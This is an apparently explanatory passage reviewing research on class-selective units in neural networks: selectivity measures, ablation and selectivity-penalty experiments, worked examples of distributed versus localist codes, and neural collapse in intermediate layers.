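In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in five convolutional layers of a version of VGG-16 that recognises both faces and objects. One was an index like that of Morcos and colleagues, with a cutoff that requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. The others were d-prime, which divides the difference in average response by the spread of the responses, and two statistical tests.

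Up to 20% of single positions within channels were face-selective by the index, but no more than 3% were by any other measure. For whole channels, d-prime gave the highest proportion, up to 35%. Averaging a channel's responses over positions gave fewer selective channels than taking its strongest response. Only the index showed a clear increase in selectivity with depth, so the finding that deeper layers are more selective depends partly on the choice of measure.

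However, when Lado and Dobs trained linear classifiers to tell one face from another using 96 channels chosen by each measure, the accuracies were very similar. The measures also agreed more in deeper layers, but only after training.

The choice of cutoff can matter more than the choice of measure. In *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, Malakhova used 300 pictures of faces, cars, dogs, and objects that look like faces to count selective channels throughout an ordinary VGG-16. She reports finding many channels selective for cars and face-like objects in the lower layers, and most of the face-related units in the fully connected layers. The result is appealing because ImageNet has no class for faces.

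But her index is the share of a channel's total activity that comes from one category, and the cutoff is 0.01. With four categories of equal size, a channel that responds equally to all of them would score about 0.25, so the cutoff can't separate selective channels from unselective ones. Her counts are therefore weak evidence about where face selectivity develops.

### Newer architectures

Most of these measurements come from older convolutional networks. Many recent image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer on. In principle, they could recognise whole objects in much earlier layers than convolutional networks do.

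Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used an automatic method to label each unit in four vision transformers. The label was whichever of 20,000 common English words best fitted the pictures that activated the unit most strongly. In the first layer, colours were the largest group of labels, and 19 units in one model were labelled "green". Colours had almost disappeared by the last layer, where objects, animals and plants were much more common. The number of different words per layer roughly doubled.

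Only one of the four models had learned from class labels. The others had learned to match pictures with captions, to fill in hidden parts of a picture, or to produce consistent descriptions of unlabelled pictures. Units that respond most to particular kinds of objects can therefore appear in late layers without one-hot targets. However, further training with labels on a narrow task, such as identifying 200 bird species, generally reduced the number of concepts and shifted them towards the task.

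These labels are much looser than class selectivity, though. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the units with above-average matches, around 320 of the 768 in each layer. They cite an earlier user study in which people found that 55% to 80% of such descriptions fit. As with fc6.1199, a good description of the pictures that activate a unit most strongly doesn't show how the unit responds to other pictures.

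Two other studies of vision transformers are relevant to the middle layers. Mohan and Naganoor (2026), in *IRIS*, report that deeper layers lose their selectivity for edge orientation as training continues, much like the deeper layers of VGG-16. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces the units that most influence the model's answer. At most layers, some of these units appear much more often for pictures of the same class. This suggests that individual units are related to class well before the output, but a unit can be influential for one class and still be active for others.

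The largest measurements concern a different question, whether separately trained models develop the same units. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They looked for pairs of units, one from each model, that were each other's closest match in activity on the same inputs. The number of these recurring units grew as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units would have about four times as many recurring ones, so their share would fall by about 60%.

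The recurring units became more selective in larger models, while the growing majority stayed unselective. For the vision models, another AI model judged selectivity by whether the 20 pictures that activated a unit most strongly shared a single visual feature. This measure has the same weakness as precision, because it leaves out the rest of the unit's activation range.

Dravid and colleagues gave one unit in a language model a much harder test. They ranked computer programs in several languages by the unit's activity and kept the top of the list. This selection matched the true set of JavaScript programs almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98, compared with 0.06 for random selection.

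No hidden unit in AlexNet is nearly as selective as this JavaScript unit, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because JavaScript made up about 6% of the programs, judging by the random score, while Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the pictures. Dravid and colleagues also chose the unit as a showcase. Still, the unit is more informative than any goldfinch unit in fc8, because the model had learned to predict text and had no output unit for "JavaScript".

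### Why is fc7 so far from one class per unit?

AlexNet's fc7 has enough units that each could, in theory, be active for at most one class. Calculating the class selectivity index again, for the class with the second-highest mean activity, shows how far fc7 is from that arrangement. If each unit were active for only one class, that mean would be zero and the second index would be −1. In the 2019 study, Gale and colleagues found an average of 0.83 in fc7, compared with 0.85 for the top class. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so its average responses to the two differed by only about 3%. The most common class among the pictures that activated it most strongly was a third one, orangutans.

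A likely reason for the gap is that AlexNet's training stopped too early, since the network still misclassified over 40% of its training pictures. Its training also lacked the penalty on activity that, in the theory, discourages sharing units. The theory covers only training pictures, but this limit doesn't explain the gap, because Gale and colleagues used AlexNet's training pictures.

The images themselves, which the theory doesn't account for, are probably another reason. Martin found that class selectivity in small networks was higher when similar inputs had the same label than when the labels were more arbitrary.

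Gale and colleagues offer a different explanation, that image classifiers don't need localist hidden units because they handle one picture at a time. Some small recurrent networks, which process a list of words one after another, do contain such units. Bowers and colleagues had argued that these units let a network hold several words in memory at once without blending them into an ambiguous pattern. This explanation predicts that selectivity should increase with the length of the list, but it didn't when Martin repeated the experiments with a variety of recurrent networks. The explanation also doesn't account for the theoretical result, in which class-specific units are optimal even though the network classifies one picture at a time.

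One could test fairly directly whether incomplete training is the main reason for the shared units by training the same network until it fits nearly all its training pictures, then recalculating the index for each fc7 unit's second class. If so, the index should fall from 0.83 towards −1.

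## What happens when class-selective units are removed, suppressed or encouraged?

Removing a class-selective hidden unit usually has little effect on a classifier's overall accuracy, although it can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes. Training can also keep most hidden units from becoming selective, with little or no loss of accuracy. The layers nearest the output behave differently, mainly because the readout depends on class information from them.

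### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues used their class selectivity index to test whether selective units matter. They ablated hidden units by fixing their activity at zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. They did this in a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

In three networks, removing the more class-selective units tended to do little or no more damage than removing the others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective channel tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet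 network, selective channels were no more important than others.

The CIFAR-10 figure could mislead because it combines all the layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and ablations do less damage in later layers, so selectivity and damage would be negatively correlated even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation one layer at a time. Selective channels were still less important in the early layers, but there was no relationship in the later ones.

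The effect of an ablation also depends on the value at which the unit is fixed. In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing channels at their average activity did more damage than fixing them at zero. One possible reason is that a selective unit is already near zero for most pictures. Setting it to zero removes only its response to its preferred class, but setting it to its average adds a false response to all the other pictures.

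### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but measured accuracy for each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed one convolutional channel at a time and tested the network on pictures it had not seen in training.

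One channel in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places responded strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in conv5, removing the channel lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

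The largest drop among 365 classes will be fairly big by chance, so these figures need a comparison. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activity, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated the result back. This removes a random combination of channels instead of a single channel. Removing single channels caused larger drops for the worst-affected class, which is good evidence that the channels specialise.

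Removing channels with a higher class selectivity index tended to harm the worst-affected class more but overall accuracy less. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a channel's removal, based on the channel's selectivity for every class. They trained it on channels from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on channels from two others. It was right for 38% of the channels, compared with about 0.3% for guessing at random among the 365 classes.

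However, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, the class that activates a channel most isn't always the one whose accuracy falls most when the channel is removed. This can happen when a channel helps with several classes. Places has no class for beds, for example, so the bed channel seems to detect an object that helps the network recognise several kinds of room.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture. Some units mattered for most classes, others only for particular classes, and some not at all.

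### Why both results can be true

The two findings are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over classes. A drop of 50 points for waterfalls lowers the average over 365 classes by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by one point in every class, the average would fall by one point, about seven times as much. A unit that helps with only one class therefore looks unimportant when judged by overall accuracy, even if it is essential to that class.

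Output units are the extreme case of class selectivity, yet each would seem nearly useless if judged only by its effect on overall accuracy. Deleting one from AlexNet removes one of its 1,000 possible answers but lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points if the classes are equally common.

This explanation is weaker for CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits, which have only ten classes each. A 50-point drop in accuracy for one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which should be easy to detect. So something else must have limited the damage from losing selective units in those networks.

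### Backup units

Redundancy is a likely reason why removing a single class-selective unit can have little effect. Suppose that two hidden units each add 10 to the school-bus logit for pictures of school buses, that this logit would otherwise be 0, and that the strongest competing logit is 8. Removing either unit leaves the school-bus logit at 10, and the network still gives the right answer. Removing both lowers it to 0, and the network gets every school bus wrong. Someone who removed the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

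To test groups of channels, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever channel would most reduce accuracy for a chosen class. On average, removing five channels from conv5 this way lowered accuracy for that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing the same number at random had a negligible effect. Selecting the most damaging channels exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the difference from random removal is large and suggests that a class typically depends on a small group of channels.

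Dropout can also be used to build redundancy into a network. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, some with correct labels and others with random labels that they had to memorise. Both kinds lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had disabled in training. Beyond that point, the networks with random labels got worse much faster. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this because they expected a memorising network to make just enough copies of its information to survive dropout.

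When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the channels of conv5, it seems to have spread class information over many channels rather than copied selective units. The largest accuracy drops for single classes became much smaller, which backup copies would also produce. But the number of channels that matched a recognisable object or other visual concept fell, whereas copying detectors should have kept that number the same or raised it.

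Ablating a single unit can therefore show that a network relies on it, but a small effect doesn't show that the unit's information is unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos mention, for example, a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing units one at a time again suggested that selectivity was unhelpful, but removing them cumulatively suggested that it was beneficial.

### How the effect changes with depth and training

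The studies so far removed units from fully trained networks. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet to see when selective units appear and when they matter. They call the network's four main groups of layers modules 4 to 7, with module 7 nearest the output.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, the first pass through the training pictures. It fell quickly over the next few epochs in modules 4 to 6 and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in module 7 until the end of training.

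Ranadive and colleagues then removed more and more channels from one module at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In modules 4 to 6 of the trained network, random removal did more damage. This fits the argument about averages, since a random set of channels probably includes many that help with a wide range of classes. But in module 7, removing the most selective channels first did more damage throughout training.

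They expected this reversal because the last layers have to supply class information for the network's answer. They also say it agrees with the results of Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship in later layers rather than a reversal. The difference may come partly from the method, because removing selective channels one after another also removes the channels that could compensate for them.

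Removing selective channels from modules 4 and 6 did more relative damage in the first epochs of training than later on, while the effect of removing random channels hardly changed. The trend was less clear in module 5. Even in the first epochs, however, removing selective channels from these modules did less damage than removing random ones.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units in the earlier modules are left over from a quick, crude solution. At the start of training, module 4 and the later layers represent pictures in similar ways, so the later layers could use class-selective features from the earlier modules almost directly. This similarity soon disappears. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the later layers use the early features this way.

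### Penalising selectivity during training

Ablation has a more basic limitation than redundancy. It tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network could have learned to do without it. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by changing the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's mean class selectivity index, averaged over the channels in each layer and then over the layers so that wide layers don't dominate. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it, with a stronger effect at larger magnitudes. The term covers only hidden layers.

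Their main experiment used ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights for each setting.

| $\alpha$ | Mean class selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from $\alpha = 0$ |

A moderate penalty on selectivity improved accuracy by about two points. The penalty could cut selectivity by two thirds before accuracy fell below that of a network trained without it, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy further and further.

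On CIFAR-10, penalizing selectivity didn't improve accuracy, but the networks needed surprisingly little of it. ResNet-20 could lose 60% of its selectivity with no drop in accuracy, and about 95% with a drop of around two points. A version of VGG-16 lost about one point of accuracy when its mean selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.03.

The evidence that networks can do without much of their selectivity is stronger than the evidence that reducing it improves accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiments with d-prime in place of the selectivity index. As before, reducing selectivity did much less harm than increasing it, but it no longer improved ResNet-18's accuracy. The two-point gain may therefore depend on the particular penalty used.

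The timing of the penalty also matters. Ranadive and colleagues applied a much stronger penalty, with $\alpha = -20$, to modules 4 to 6 of ResNet-50. Applying it from the start of training clearly reduced accuracy, but starting it after the first epoch avoided most of the harm, and starting it at the fifth epoch had almost no effect. When they switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

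They conclude that early selectivity is essential to successful training. That may be true, but the penalty is so strong that it could disrupt early training in other ways. With a mean index of 0.35, it would add 7 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy of a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes. They also found that strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs made the network much worse, so at least part of the harm could come from adding any large term to the loss at that stage.

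### Could the selectivity be hidden in combinations of units?

A network might satisfy the penalty and still be selective. Suppose one unit averages 5 for cats and 4 for dogs, while another averages 4 for cats and 5 for dogs. Each has an index of only 0.11. But subtracting the second unit from the first gives an average of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so a simple combination of the two is clearly selective. More generally, rotating a layer's activity can lower the selectivity measured in single units without removing it from the layer.

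Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only rotated the activity. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers while ignoring rotations and similar linear changes. If rotation were the only change, a penalised network should have been as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one. It was less similar to the ordinary network at every penalty strength except the weakest one on Tiny ImageNet, so the penalty had done more than rotate the activity.

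As a second check, they searched for the rotation of each layer that made its coordinates as selective as possible. They chose the rotation using one set of pictures and measured selectivity on another. Selectivity was always higher than in the original units, as expected, but on average it fell as the penalty became stronger. The penalty had therefore also reduced selectivity in combinations of units.

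This measure, which they call an upper bound, is the best result of a numerical search that could miss a better rotation. The index also requires non-negative values, so they shifted each rotated coordinate until its lowest value was zero. Suppose a coordinate averages 10 for one class and 0 for the others, but falls to −10 for a single picture. The shift raises the averages to 20 and 10, so the index is only (20 − 10)/(20 + 10), or 0.33. The values are therefore more useful for comparing penalties than for measuring how much selectivity a layer contains.

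The final two convolutional layers of both ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 were an exception, with nearly the same recoverable selectivity whatever the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty may have had less effect there because these layers are so close to the logits.

This explanation is quite convincing for the last layer. In a ResNet, the readout takes weighted sums of the average activity of each channel in the final convolutional layer. If the network classifies well, these sums must favour particular classes. A penalty on single units can change how many units contribute to each sum, but it can't remove the sums without harming classification. The argument is weaker for the layer before, because its output is processed further before it reaches the readout.

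So the exception is expected, given the targets and the readout. It shows that class information remains easy to extract just before the output, even when training discourages individual units from carrying it.

### Encouraging selectivity

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful than penalising it. In ResNet-18, even the smallest reward Leavitt and Morcos tried ($\alpha = 0.1$) significantly reduced accuracy. At $\alpha = 5$, accuracy was about 25%, less than half its normal level. Accuracy also fell in the other networks.

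The researchers tested several explanations for the drop in accuracy. A unit can get a high selectivity index by staying silent for nearly every picture, but most units were still active for at least 80% of pictures when accuracy had already dropped. Rewarding selectivity left some units in ResNet-20 permanently inactive, but accuracy still fell when the researchers changed the activation function to prevent this. Practically all units changed their preferred class at least once, so the reward did not lock them into their initial preference. Phasing in the reward reduced the harm only slightly.

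This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory of neural collapse, in which the best possible last hidden layer can consist entirely of class-specific units. That theory is about the loss on training pictures and covers only the last hidden layer, while Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy on test pictures and usually rewarded selectivity in every hidden layer. Early class-specific units might discard details that later layers need.

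The reward also doesn't ensure that every class has a unit. If each of the 512 units in ResNet-18's last hidden layer responded to only one of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, chosen at random, about 15 classes would have no unit. Pictures from those classes would produce no activity in the layer, so the network couldn't tell them apart. The cross-entropy term penalizes this outcome, but the selectivity term would still have its best possible value.

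Other researchers encourage selectivity to make networks easier to interpret. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-Specific Filters*, for instance, describes a way to train convolutional filters to respond to only one or a few classes. The method is meant to reduce the many-to-many relationship between filters and classes that training normally produces.

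Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Class-Specific Unit*, train every unit in the last hidden layer to respond to a single class, so that one can trace a decision back to a few units. They also derive that the softmax output then gives all the wrong classes the same probability.

For example, suppose there are four classes with one unit each, and each unit has a weight of 1 to its own class and −1/3 to the others, as in the ideal solution for a ReLU layer. If a picture of a chicken activates only the chicken unit, with a value of 3, the chicken logit is 3 and the other three are −1. The softmax output is about 0.95 for chicken and 0.017 for each of the other classes.

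The units are easier to interpret, but the outputs no longer show which other classes a particular chicken resembles. A single number only measures how strongly the picture activates the chicken unit.

Zheng and colleagues built in the units' preferences, as Kim and Kim did with their fixed readout, so finding those preferences doesn't show whether the earlier layers use class-specific units or a distributed code.

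### First layers and last layers

Leavitt and Morcos also ran versions of their experiment with the extra term applied only to the first three or the last three layers. These versions provide the most direct evidence on whether selectivity matters more near the output.

| | ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on first three layers | accuracy rose | little or no effect |
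| Penalty on last three layers | rose by less than half a point, only with weak penalties | accuracy fell |
| Reward on first three layers | accuracy fell | accuracy fell |
| Reward on last three layers | accuracy fell | accuracy fell |

They conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. They had thought that rewarding it in the last three layers might help, since the output has to be selective anyway, but accuracy fell immediately. The readout can use units that each respond to several classes, so forcing units to specialise adds an unnecessary restriction.

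This fits the reversal in ResNet-50, where the most selective channels were especially important only in the last module. Late layers must provide class information to the readout, so removing their most selective units or suppressing their selectivity is more likely to affect the network's answers. Such an effect confirms that the network uses these units, but it would be easy to predict from their position near the output.

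In earlier layers, the results are less predictable and more informative about the network. The large drops for bedrooms and waterfalls came from conv5, three layers before the output, where no label assigns a channel to beds or falling water. A network's accuracy doesn't reveal how selective its hidden units are. The two groups of ResNet-18 networks had the same one-hot targets and about the same accuracy, but their mean selectivity indices were 0.35 and 0.12.

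## Why does selectivity at the output say little about earlier layers?

Earlier layers need not represent classes with dedicated units just because the output layer has one unit that responds to each class. The last hidden layer affects the output only through weighted sums, and very different hidden codes can give the same sums.

### Eight classes from three shared units

Suppose the last hidden layer has only three units, each either off (0) or on (1). Three such units have eight possible patterns, enough to give each of eight classes its own. Let $c_{j,i}$ be the value of unit $i$ in the pattern for class $j$, and let the readout be

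$$o_j = \beta\sum_{i=1}^{3}(2c_{j,i}-1)(2h_i-1)$$

Each bracket is 1 for "on" and −1 for "off", so a unit adds $\beta$ to a class's logit if it matches that class's pattern and subtracts $\beta$ if it doesn't. If $d$ of the three units don't match, the logit is $\beta(3-2d)$. This is an ordinary linear readout. With $\beta = 2$, for example, the logit for the class with pattern 101 is $4h_1 - 4h_2 + 4h_3 - 2$.

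The table gives the patterns, and the network's response to a picture of class F.

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Logit | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.017 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | −6 | 0.000006 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.0003 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.017 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.947 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.0003 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.017 |

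The other classes work the same way, so the softmax output for the correct class is always about 0.95. Output unit F averages 0.947 for its own class and about 0.008 for the rest, which gives it a class selectivity index of 0.98. The raw logits are also localist, since the correct class's logit is always 6 and no other exceeds 2.

The hidden units are much less selective than the output units. Each is on for four classes and off for the other four. Its highest class mean is 1 and its average over the other seven classes is 3/7, so its selectivity index is (1 − 3/7) / (1 + 3/7) = 0.4. Raising $\beta$ to 4 would bring the correct softmax output to 0.999 without changing the hidden units.

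The output unit is specific to one class because it combines the states of three hidden units, none of which is specific on its own. In this network, the softmax output for a class is a product of three factors, one per hidden unit. With $\beta = 2$, each factor is 0.982 if the unit matches the class's pattern and 0.018 if it doesn't. The pattern for class F is unit 1 on, unit 2 off and unit 3 on. If all three units match, the output for F is 0.982³, or 0.947, and a single mismatch brings it below 0.02.

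I chose this code by hand, so it shows that such a code is possible but not that training usually produces one. But training can produce something similar, as it did in Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's classifiers, which developed a binary code in their last hidden layer.

### Different hidden layers behind the same outputs

Unlike the example with three units for eight classes, AlexNet's fc7 has about four units per class. That leaves room for units dedicated to single classes, but we can't tell from the outputs whether the network uses them.

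We can show this by inserting a new layer of eight ReLU units, one per class, between the three binary units and the output. Each new unit computes the number of binary units that match its class's pattern, minus the number that don't, minus 2. If all three match, the result is 1. Otherwise it is negative, and the ReLU outputs 0. The new last hidden layer is therefore perfectly class-specific. If the weight from the unit for class $k$ to the logit for class $j$ is $\beta(3-2d)$, where $d$ is now the number of places in which the two classes' patterns differ, all the logits are the same as before.

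The two networks assign identical probabilities to all eight classes. Every unit in the last hidden layer has an index of 0.4 in the first network and 1 in the second. The second network also shows that a class-specific last hidden layer can directly follow a layer with no class-specific units.

We can go the other way too. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix with no negative entries, and add a layer that multiplies the activity by $A$. A ReLU leaves the result unchanged because it is never negative, and a new readout can undo the mixing:

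$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$$

Suppose $A$ gives each new unit the full activity of one class-specific unit plus half the activity of each of the others. Each new unit then has a value of 1 for one class and 0.5 for the rest, so its index falls to 0.33. The outputs stay the same for every picture, including pictures the network was not trained on.

The outputs do set a lower limit on the size of the last hidden layer. If the wrong classes always received equal probabilities, the logits for eight classes would need seven independent directions, and a linear readout can't produce those from fewer than seven units. This limit doesn't determine how the units divide the classes among themselves. It also doesn't apply to earlier layers, since the nonlinear layers after them can create new directions.

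In trained networks, too, the selectivity of hidden units can vary with little change in the results at the output. Leavitt and Morcos found this when they penalised selectivity.

### Classes with nothing in common

Output units can be selective for a class even if its members share no feature. If each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 is given a random label from 1 to 10, each label covers roughly 500 frogs, 500 trucks and 500 pictures from each of the other eight classes. A network with enough capacity can still memorise the labels. Once its loss is below ln 2 on every training picture, each softmax unit is a perfect localist unit for about 5,000 pictures that have nothing in common except the label.

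Zhu, Ding and colleagues ran an experiment with random labels in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021). *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites this experiment as evidence that neural collapse may depend only on the labels.

Someone who looked only at the output units' responses to training pictures would find ten highly selective units in both this network and one trained on the correct labels. But in this network, unit 4 responding only to class 4 can't mean that the network has learned what class 4 looks like, because the pictures in that class share no distinctive appearance.

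Testing the two networks on new pictures would distinguish them, because the one with random labels would get only about 10% right, no better than guessing. High accuracy on new pictures is therefore good evidence that a network has learned something general about its classes. The selectivity of the output units doesn't provide this evidence. Even high accuracy doesn't show how the hidden layers encode what they have learned, because the three-bit code and the class-specific code could generalise equally well.

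### How far back does the choice of loss matter?

The examples so far show that networks with similar outputs can have different hidden codes. We can see how much these codes differ in large image classifiers by comparing networks that learned the same labels with different losses.

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses or loss variants. The losses included ordinary softmax cross-entropy, label smoothing, separate yes-or-no outputs, squared error, and cosine softmax, which bases the logits on the angle between the activity and each class's weights. All nine used the same one-hot labels.

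They compared layers with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, one records how similar the activity is for every pair of pictures, after subtracting the averages. If the resulting tables for two layers are $S_X$ and $S_Y$, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} S_X(a,b)\,S_Y(a,b)}{\|S_X\|\,\|S_Y\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two layers have the same pattern of similarities between pictures.

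Most layers were highly similar regardless of the loss. Consistent differences appeared only in about the last third of the network, from around block 13 onwards. There they were large, especially in the last hidden layer, as some of the results show:

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Car models, last hidden layer only | Car models, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
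| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Separate outputs | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Class separation is one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance between pictures of the same class to the average over all pairs of pictures. It would be 1 if all pictures of a class produced activity in the same direction. The two columns on the right cover a different task, recognising car models. In the first, the network stayed fixed and only a new linear classifier was trained on the task. In the second, all the weights could change.

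ImageNet accuracies are within a point of each other, but class separation more than doubles from the top row to the bottom. The last hidden layer of the squared-error networks had also lost much of the information a linear classifier needs to tell car models apart. Retraining the whole network removed the difference. This fits the finding that the earlier layers were similar, although retraining could also have repaired earlier layers that differed.

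Changing one setting of a single loss, the temperature in cosine softmax, had a comparable effect. The temperature controls how strongly differences in angle affect the output. Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 77.6%, while class separation in the last hidden layer rose from 0.56 to 0.77, so accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

Kornblith and colleagues also measured how often hidden units were active. With softmax cross-entropy, 92.8% of the values in the last hidden layer were above zero. A unit that is active for only one of 1,000 classes would be zero for at least 99.9% of pictures, so at most about 7% of the units could be single-class units. With squared error, cosine softmax and one other variant, fewer than 25% of the values were above zero. Many more units could therefore be single-class units, but this result doesn't show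 that any are.

This study is strong evidence that the choice of loss mainly affects the layers near the output. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the labels, because every network had the same labels, and these could influence the early layers in the same way under all nine losses. CKA also ignores rotations, so two layers with a CKA of 1 could still have entirely different individual units.

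### Recovering classes that the labels had merged

Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify the pictures with one output unit per pair, so nothing in the training rewarded it for telling an airplane from a dog.

By the usual measures, the network's last hidden layer collapsed into five clusters. But each cluster still contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. In one cluster, for example, pictures of airplanes produced activity closer to that of other airplane pictures than to that of dog pictures. This structure remained after 1,000 epochs of training.

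To test how much of the original labelling had survived, they used a three-step procedure:

1. They reduced the activity within each of the five clusters to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together.
2. They used an algorithm to split each cluster into two groups, without showing it the original labels. This gave ten reconstructed classes.
3. They trained a linear classifier on the last hidden layer to predict the reconstructed classes, and tested it on new pictures with the original ten labels.

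The classifier was right on more than 93% of the test pictures, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. The researchers had to specify that each cluster contained two groups, and they matched the groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. But these choices could not have produced 93% if the layer had lost the distinction between the two classes in each pair, because splitting each pair at random would give around 50%.

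The distinction between airplanes and dogs came from the pictures, so it must have passed through every layer up to the last hidden one. The output unit for "airplane or dog" responds to both, so its response doesn't show this distinction. A network can therefore make distinctions internally that a selective output unit doesn't show.

The reverse experiment is a milder version of random labelling. Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, giving 20 classes and 20 output units. Two of those units stood for cats, but no visible feature distinguished one group of cats from the other. Early in training, the last hidden layer formed ten clusters, which matched the real classes. It separated into 20 clusters, matching the new labels, only later, and even at the end the two halves of a class were closer to each other than to other classes. The pictures therefore continued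 to shape the hidden layer even though the labels determined what each output unit stood for.

How much detail about the original classes survives training on merged labels depends on the classes, the network and the training settings. CIFAR-100 has 20 official groups of five related classes. A ResNet-18 trained on those groups kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but mixed up bicycles with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. Classes grouped at random stayed much better separated. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the finer clusters appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and their clarity varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

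### Class structure in intermediate layers

There is also evidence that classes affect layers well before the last few. If neural collapse extends back through a network, we might be able to infer more about earlier layers from the output layer than argued so far.

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18 on five small image datasets. After training, they passed the training images through each network and measured collapse after every layer. In most cases, the variation within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept growing through to the last layer. On handwritten digits and house numbers, choosing the nearest class mean in a fairly early layer gave the same answer as the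 whole network.

This is the strongest evidence against a sharp division between class-related late layers and class-free early ones, but it comes mostly from the easiest datasets. On CIFAR-100, the nearest-mean rule matched the network only in the final layers, and training did not significantly reduce within-class variation. All the measurements used training images, so they don't show whether new images would cluster as early.

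In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (2023), Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues found something similar in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on four small datasets. They counted a layer as collapsed if variation within classes was less than about 20% of the total. This is a much weaker standard than the original definition, which requires that variation to tend to zero. When a network's last hidden layer had collapsed by their standard, so had every layer from some earlier point onward. The class means came close to a simplex frame only in the deepest layers. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) also describes the deepest layer as usually closer to collapse than intermediate layers, without reaching it exactly.

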